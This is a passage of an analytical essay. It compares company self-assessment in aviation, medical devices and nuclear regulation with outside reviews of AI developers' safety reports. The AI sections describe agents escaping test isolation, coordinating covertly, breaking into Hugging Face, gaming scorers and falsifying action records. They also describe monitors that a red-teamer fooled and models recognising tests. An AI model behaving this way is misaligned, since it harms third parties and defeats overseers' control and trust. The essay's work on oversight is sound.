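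The penalties for earlier interference had been small. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on unit members, according to HSToday. Simulator training would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on the Southwest order alone.

An expert panel required by Congress interviewed more than 250 people for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The panel found that Boeing's restructuring of its ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish unit members through their pay or their place in the order for furloughs (temporary layoffs). The EU's conditions for accredited in-house bodies would not necessarily remove that threat. Later that year, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still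 struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure at Boeing.

Boeing has recovered only part of the authority it lost. The FAA stopped it from issuing *airworthiness certificates*, which clear individual aircraft to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA had already renewed the unit's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025, so Boeing's employees are still making findings for the regulator in late 2026.

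Delegation did not shift liability to the FAA. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that crash victims could not sue the government for negligence over the FAA's decision to check only some of a manufacturer's work. Boeing remained responsible for its design, and in 2021 it accepted liability to the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight.

### The PIP breast implants

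The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants to an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women. From about 2001, it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law requires a notified body to assess high-risk medical devices, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to do this.

TÜV approved and audited PIP's quality system, a form of assessment that relies heavily on the manufacturer's records. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling employees to hide the truth from TÜV's auditors. A French court convicted him of aggravated fraud in 2013.

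Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had examined PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

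The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law determines when patients can sue them for negligence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because there was no evidence that TÜV had reason to be suspicious.

French judges were more willing to hold TÜV responsible. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour and ordered a new hearing. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent from September 2006 until the scandal broke in 2010. A manufacturer's fraud did not automatically excuse the certifier, but claimants had to show that the certifier had missed a warning.

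The PIP breast implant fraud is weaker evidence than it first seems that being paid by a client compromises an assessor. TÜV wanted to keep PIP as a client, which may have made it less inclined to investigate, but the law did not require the checks that would most easily have caught the fraud. France's health regulator, which did not have PIP as a paying client, also missed the fraud until 2010, when its inspectors visited after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. TÜV's most obvious handicap was a lack of information, because PIP knew when the auditors were coming and what they would look at.

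The EU has since addressed that problem. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. As in the Gujarat experiment, manufacturers can no longer prepare for every check, but they still choose their assessors, which the plants in Gujarat did not.

### The Fukushima regulator

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors. Three of them melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for much smaller waves.

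The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 accident, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate. In the commission's 2012 report, Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster", and the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator.

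According to the commission, both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could knock out all its power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instructions. The agency's decision to let the company act voluntarily, despite having information that could have justified an order, is much better evidence of a failure of independence than anything in the PIP case.

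The ministry's position is only part of the explanation. The commission thought the regulators' lack of expertise had also helped the industry to capture them, since officials who know less than the company must rely on its advice. The regulators also lacked TEPCO's 2008 estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which the company did not give the agency until four days before the disaster.

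The Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to provide a second check from outside the ministry. When it considered long power failures in 1993, it asked the power companies to draft the reasons plants did not need to prepare for them. Moving the agency to another ministry might therefore have changed little if the agency had still depended on the industry's knowledge.

Japan replaced both bodies in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. The law also restricts the authority's officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, which gives them less reason to please a future employer. But the authority still needs people who understand reactors, and many such people have worked in the industry.

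TEPCO was liable for the damage under a statute that does not require proof of negligence. Evacuees also sued the state for failing to make the company act. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected their claims by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered a seawall based on the 2008 estimate, the plant would probably still have flooded, because the actual tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought other precautions, such as watertight doors, could have prevented the accident. If the majority was right, a more independent regulator might have made a better assessment and still not prevented the disaster.

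### The case for delegation

The FAA has delegated findings to industry for more than 50 years, and other countries' aviation authorities do the same. In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. While this delegation was in place, the death rate on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before the first 737 MAX crash, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

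Pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also affect that record, so certification doesn't explain all of it. Much of the improvement also came before 2009. In that period, the FAA itself appointed more of the engineers who acted for it, and they dealt with it directly. The House committee quotes a former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems and thought the new one had removed an important check. He said engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

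Supporters of delegation also have a fair point about expertise. The FAA could not have replaced 1,500 specialists with a few dozen engineers, and people who had never worked on the aircraft might not have thought to ask about a single sensor. Two senior Republicans on the House committee argued that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that proved wrong (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General’s Boeing…*, 2020). The Inspector General agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process (Insurance Journal, 2021). The Democratic staff argued that the rules therefore needed repair, since an aircraft that complied with them could crash twice in five months.

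The evidence on MCAS seems to support keeping the company's engineers in the process while changing whom they answer to. The engineers had the knowledge, and the FAA had the authority to stop the project. Congress took roughly this approach in 2020, but it left Boeing in control of the engineers' pay and furloughs.

### Selection by disaster

These three cases cannot show that assessors without independence make more mistakes. They are well known because something went terribly wrong, and assessments of products that worked, such as safe implants, don't lead to parliamentary inquiries.

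Company employees approved about 94% of aviation certification activities in 2018. If delegation had no effect on safety and flaws were equally likely in every activity, investigators would still trace roughly 94 of every 100 missed flaws to a company assessor. We should therefore expect to find a company assessor behind a fatal flaw whether delegation is dangerous or harmless.

The signs of trouble that investigators find after a disaster have the same weakness. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records and found that colleagues had dismissed some engineers' doubts, but the records of an airliner that never crashed might contain similar exchanges about doubts that turned out to be mistaken. Likewise, it is worrying that 39% of unit members perceived undue pressure, but without the same survey at other manufacturers, we can't tell whether Boeing was unusual.

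Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, faced a tsunami of similar height and had the same regulator. It shut down safely, largely because its owner had built on higher ground. The regulator's lack of independence left safety dependent on each company's caution, but it did not make a disaster inevitable.

A single disaster can still disprove a claim that some arrangement is enough by itself. PIP, for example, showed that an outside certificate does not rule out fraud. To learn how much delegation changes the risk, the FAA could compare how often the findings it keeps and the findings it delegates later lead to mandatory repairs. The comparison would need to adjust for difficulty, since the FAA should be keeping the riskiest findings for itself.

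## AI developers' assessments compared with outside reviews

Since 2025, a few outsiders have examined AI developers' safety assessments, sometimes with the same confidential evidence as the developer. Unlike accident investigators, who begin with a known failure, they did this before anyone knew whether the assessments were right. Most of this work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and much of it concerns Anthropic.

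### Anthropic's first sabotage report

Anthropic uses *sabotage risk* to mean the danger that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by weakening the company's safety research or planting hidden flaws in its code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this risk was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025.

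Their case relied on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its own internal review and samples of test data. The reviewers asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, and planned to check its answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. They managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. They could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

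The list of assumptions led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn not to write them down, and monitors that read the chain of thought would then miss them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic lied, since it found the contrary evidence itself, but it did so only after METR asked.

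The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low. Their published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft. Their main remaining disagreement was about what a model can do without visible reasoning. They thought Opus 4 might be unable to plan a complicated deception that way, but might still pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, or recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's tests might not reveal either. The reviewers still thought a catastrophe unlikely, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable.

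### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

That reassurance weakens as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that conclusion but gives mixed assessments of the claims behind it.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
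|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agrees |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees |

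The second claim is worth little without the third, because a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something. The reviewers doubted this for two reasons. First, a model may behave well because it recognises an artificial test, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the results. Second, the reviewers knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In METR's own measurements, for instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, although differences in set-up and cheat-detection methods make that comparison unreliable.

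The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey and reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But its system card showed that three participants had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

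The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Also, if Anthropic questioned only those who had said yes, anyone who had wrongly said no would have had no reason to reconsider. In *Glenn*, Justice Breyer gave credit for checks that penalise mistakes in either direction, and a follow-up limited to yes answers would not do that.

Some of what Anthropic told the reviewers privately made the model look safer. In one test, Opus 4.6 had appeared good at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed that the test had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This slightly reduced the reviewers' concern about the model's stealth, but it also made them slightly more likely to expect mistakes in the report's other experiments.

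Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and the only redaction replaced one minor point with a less revealing version. But readers of a published review cannot know whether a company has vetoed a harsher one. METR wants companies in future to be able to remove only sensitive information.

### Sound conclusions with inadequate evidence

METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed one section of a separate document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. The reviewers thought the staff survey was too small and its questions too crude, and that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed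 up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the survey.

The reviewers nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, but they would probably have disagreed without evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The sabotage reviewers similarly acknowledged that they would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

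So agreement in these reviews does not mean that Anthropic had proved its case when it released the model, because some of the evidence that persuaded the reviewers did not exist yet. Like the committee in *Oracle*, the company may have reached the right answer without being able to show it to a sceptic. The reviews also came too late to stop the release.

The objections to the survey are also relevant to a measure that Anthropic introduced in September 2026, which uses its own models' ratings to estimate how much of its AI research Claude leads. A manager can't pressure a model as they might the sixteen colleagues surveyed, but the model could have the biases that experiments have found in AI graders. The measure is therefore poor evidence that Claude's role is still small enough to be safe, unless people have checked a sample of the ratings.

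### The direction of the errors

In the three reviews, outsiders brought to light four errors or misleading statements. Three made the risk look smaller: the answer about pressure on the chain of thought, the survey summary that left out five people's first answers, and the missing answer counted as a "no". The fourth, the flawed stealth test, made the model look more dangerous.

A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of one. If each error were equally likely to favour the company or count against it, at least three of four would still favour it about 31% of the time. Reviewers also look harder for understated risks than for overstated ones when a report says a model is safe. A better test would be to recheck a random sample of the claims in many reports, including claims that a model is dangerous.

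Anthropic has also published conclusions against its own interest. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers another disclosure in that report more serious, an eleven-month gap in the company's protections against biological misuse.

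### Biological and chemical risk

Outsiders have had less opportunity to check Anthropic's conclusions about weapons. A model meets one of the company's thresholds, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did not meet this threshold.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short, but its authors had only the public evidence. They found that the decision depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspected that an automated test had underestimated the model, and estimated that the people who took the same test had two to ten times the model's resources.

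They most strongly criticized the lack of outside review. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other dangers, such as autonomous action, but disclosed no equivalent check for chemical and biological weapons. This matters because expert opinion is harder to verify from a published summary than a test score is. A reader can't tell whether the experts disagreed, or how Anthropic weighed their answers.

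SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, has reported on one of Anthropic's earlier risk assessments. *Review of the CB risk determination* cites that work in describing what it considers the minimum for an outside review: the reviewer should see all the non-public data behind the company's decision, receive answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion about the risk. SecureBio's policy is to publish its own findings alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody can take them out of context.

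### METR's Frontier Risk Report

All these reviews started from an argument that Anthropic had written. METR instead made its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, the companies had no approval rights over the final text.

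The report asked whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, could start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a very small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

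This is compatible with Anthropic's sabotage report, which treated a *persistent* rogue deployment as a small part of the risk. But a reader of Anthropic's overall verdict might not have guessed that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment.

The project also tested safeguards by having a METR researcher spend three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled some of the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. This supports Anthropic's claim that monitoring limited Opus 4.6, but it also shows that monitoring relies heavily on models continuing to reason in writing.

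The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a report of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others invented results or hid what they had done. The incidents came from company publications, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. They show that such behaviour happens at several developers, but not how often. A company that searches carefully and reports everything will appear more often in such a collection than one that does neither.

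In its progress report, METR calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That may well be true, but METR is judging its own work, in a document that thanks donors for their support.

### OpenAI's controls before the Hugging Face attack

Two months later, in July 2026, some of the behaviour in that report caused real damage when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff ran the test with certain safeguards off and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sealed environment. An internal store supplied any extra software, so agents did not need the public internet to get it.

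OpenAI does not seem to have published a detailed account of these controls before the incident, so outsiders had no claim to test in advance. But its later report describes several occasions on which its own staff could have recognised that the isolation was failing:

- In May, agents in training began using the software store to leave messages for one another, and some gained internet access that they were not supposed to have. Around 26 May an internal team noticed examples of both.
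- On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were communicating through the store and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy activity had crashed the store, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
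- On 8 July agents began exploiting another weakness to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity, and a day later it connected this to Hugging Face, which had already disclosed an intrusion on 16 July.

On 27 June, staff judged that the test could continue. On 7 July, they judged that the repaired environment was safe enough to use, which proved wrong within about a day. Both decisions were self-assessments, although nobody wrote a system card about them.

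OpenAI attributes part of the failure to information not reaching the right people. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Similarly, engineers had seen the crucial weaknesses in the 737 MAX, but the FAA had not heard about them. OpenAI's report contains no sign that commercial pressure influenced either decision, but OpenAI itself decided what to investigate.

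Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from missed signals that OpenAI itself had disclosed. Such admissions are easier to believe than claims that favour the company. For example, OpenAI also claimed that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. That may be correct, but the outside reviewers did not check it.

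### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three researchers from AI safety nonprofits to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they could see more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

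They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer into passing them.

METR also explained the attack differently from OpenAI. In July OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can guard against theft by storing the solutions more securely, but agents trying to deceive a scorer may find another way to do it.

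Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. The reviewers found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. Any assessor who relies on such records, inside or outside the company, must now consider whether an agent has altered them.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers therefore could not establish why staff had let the test continue in June, or whether the company had fixed the problem. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, says the excluded compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging both the severity of the incident and the repairs (*After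 OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express).

The researchers also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. According to the same article in The Indian Express, Cotra said the team's view of the incident changed a lot over that period, and that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. A review that ended after the planned two days would have been much less accurate, and its readers might not have known that.

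The researchers used AI models to analyse the material because there was too much for a person to read in the time. Wijk complained that these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. The analysing models were similar to those under investigation, which may have made the problem worse, since related models can share blind spots.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report.

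METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They disclose in a footnote that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive findings. Unlike the garages in New York, which feared losing customers, METR had no fee to lose, but it still had a reason to be gentle because a developer can refuse access next time. As with other disclosures of a conflict, readers can't tell from the footnote which passages to discount or by how much.

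OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and promised to improve its support for future investigations. In October 2026 METR announced that OpenAI had since let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks stress-testing its internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and that the two had found a number of new vulnerabilities. This testing provides some of the missing information about safeguards, but not about OpenAI's decisions in May and June.

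### A dispute that access would not settle

In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed over the safeguards that GPT-5.3-Codex needed. More access would not have resolved the dispute, because both sides already had the full text of OpenAI's framework but had no one with the authority to say what it meant.

METR reviews whether a developer's conclusion about danger is well supported, not whether the developer has kept its promises. A company can break its own policy by releasing a safe model, or follow every step and still release a dangerous one. California's SB 53 allows the attorney general to take a developer to court for breaching its own framework, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whose reading of this framework was correct.

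### A small and selected sample

METR's publications list includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or parts of them, two of which appeared in October and November 2026. It includes no equivalent reviews for Google or Meta. For OpenAI, it includes METR's own evaluations and recommendations on the testing of one open-weight model, gpt-oss.

Anthropic may be unusual in its willingness to submit to review. A company that doubts its assessments has less reason to invite outsiders, so the reviewed reports are probably better than the average unreviewed one. Even for Anthropic, METR's agreement with the first three conclusions is only modest evidence. With a hypothetical error rate of one in three, reviewers who caught every wrong conclusion would still agree three times in a row about 30% of the time.

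The reviewers and the developer could also both be wrong. The reviewers worked largely from evidence that Anthropic had produced, and a very low probability of catastrophe is almost impossible to check against events, because months without a disaster would be likely whether the risk were one in a million or one in a hundred.

Nobody knows how many errors there are in assessments that outsiders never saw. The advice on 27 June to let a test continue, for example, became public only because of what the agents did two weeks later. Random back-checks made it possible to estimate the error rate for the auditors in Gujarat. METR has proposed that AI companies log every serious case of agent misbehaviour and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. This would uncover more failures, but it would still select cases by their bad outcomes. A sample of ordinary internal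 decisions would be more useful for estimating an error rate, and would have to include minor ones.

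## Safety committees and internal audit at AI developers

Only someone who can see all of a company's routine safety decisions can draw a fair sample of them. Directors and employees are better placed to do this than outsiders who visit for six days. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees its safety work, and two states have some power over that committee because OpenAI began as a charity.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

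In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the sole right to appoint its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments. These appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and, more briefly, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

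The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and deploying models, and the memorandum calls for a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, although the memorandum gives the state no express veto. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. Other experts and advocates told CalMatters that the company could still end up in control.

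OpenAI Group's directors usually balance competing interests, but the agreements also require them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI's rule is nearly as strict as the old rule for trustees, but much harder to enforce. A beneficiary could win against a self-dealing trustee without proving a motive, whereas a court applying OpenAI's rule would have to determine the directors' motives. That would be difficult because a director who wants to launch a model for the money can nearly always say that launching it will benefit humanity sooner.

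It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". The launch date, for example, is a commercial decision that also determines how long the safety team has for its tests. The decision is mixed, like the doctor's judgment in *Pegram*, which the Supreme Court did not treat as fiduciary. If OpenAI classified launch dates as commercial, much of the pressure on its safety staff would fall outside the rule.

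### Directors with two seats

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. In September 2026 every other foundation director also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee's other members therefore all oversaw the company for the foundation while helping to run it.

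Both states required OpenAI to reduce this overlap within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. Delaware requires at least two foundation directors, including the chair, to stay off the company's board. California requires at least one "current" foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the foundation's board. Read literally, California's wording seems to require someone who already held both seats to give up the company seat, while OpenAI could meet Delaware's requirement by appointing a new foundation director.

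About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named a second director of this kind. It had instead added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY Mellon to both boards. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. In any case, neither state required the second director to join the safety committee.

Vélez and Vince also run companies that buy OpenAI's products, and Not For Private Gain thinks this may create conflicts of interest. Vince was to chair OpenAI's audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. The memorandum allows only independent directors on that committee, but lets OpenAI's board decide who is independent. A customer's interest is less worrying than a large shareholding, since a bank that relies on OpenAI's models has its own reasons to want them safe. But after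 *Oracle*, an outsider might reasonably ask to see the board's reasoning on independence.

The states also required directors who hold two seats to attend annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors who oversee the company how to be independent of it.

The foundation held shares worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this financial stake could bias the committee toward speed. The mission-only rule does not fully remove this risk, because a director could sincerely believe that a richer foundation would do more for humanity. In the accounting experiments, people with a side to take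 also seem to have believed their own valuations.

### What the committee has decided

Most public knowledge of the committee's decisions comes from Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed a release many other times. He also said the committee had met no resistance.

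This shows that the committee does more than approve what management submits. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee caught serious dangers or missed others. It is also unclear whether managers did not resist because they respect the committee or because it asked only for delays that caused them little inconvenience.

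Even less is known about the committee's role before the attack on Hugging Face. Its authority over how OpenAI develops models seems broad enough to cover the test environment, but the decision on 27 June to let the test continue followed advice from staff on call. The committee could not have overruled that decision if nobody brought it to them. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. Its members would be judging their own response if they had known about the earlier escapes, and otherwise they should be asking why nobody told them.

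The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI could have assigned staff without announcing it. If it has not, the members would depend on the people they oversee for nearly everything they read, much as TEPCO's regulators depended on TEPCO. The memorandum offers a remedy by requiring the company to lend the foundation any staff it reasonably needs and giving the foundation's board the final say if the two disagree.

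The law gives little protection to the internal reviewers below the committee, such as the Safety Advisory Group. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, this framework, unlike the Preparedness Framework, does not assign judgments about thresholds and safeguards to the group. It also mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaching the Frontier Governance Framework. If the campaign's reading is right, OpenAI could bypass the Safety Advisory Group without breaching the framework that California can most easily enforce.

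### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims:

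- **Unfair competition:** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance:** This covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

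Neither claim seems to depend on the duty of care that a private victim would have to establish in a negligence case.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

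Those penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta says there have been at least 80 incidents, a figure based on OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, not on confirmed attacks. If each incident counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the court counted every person OpenAI had misled, the total could be far higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders may matter more than the penalties.

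OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The claim that other labs face the same challenge might help OpenAI if a court compares its precautions with theirs, but it could also mean that the whole industry tests unsafely.

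The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on the company in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the complaint says OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an official with legal power to demand documents had learned little beyond what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

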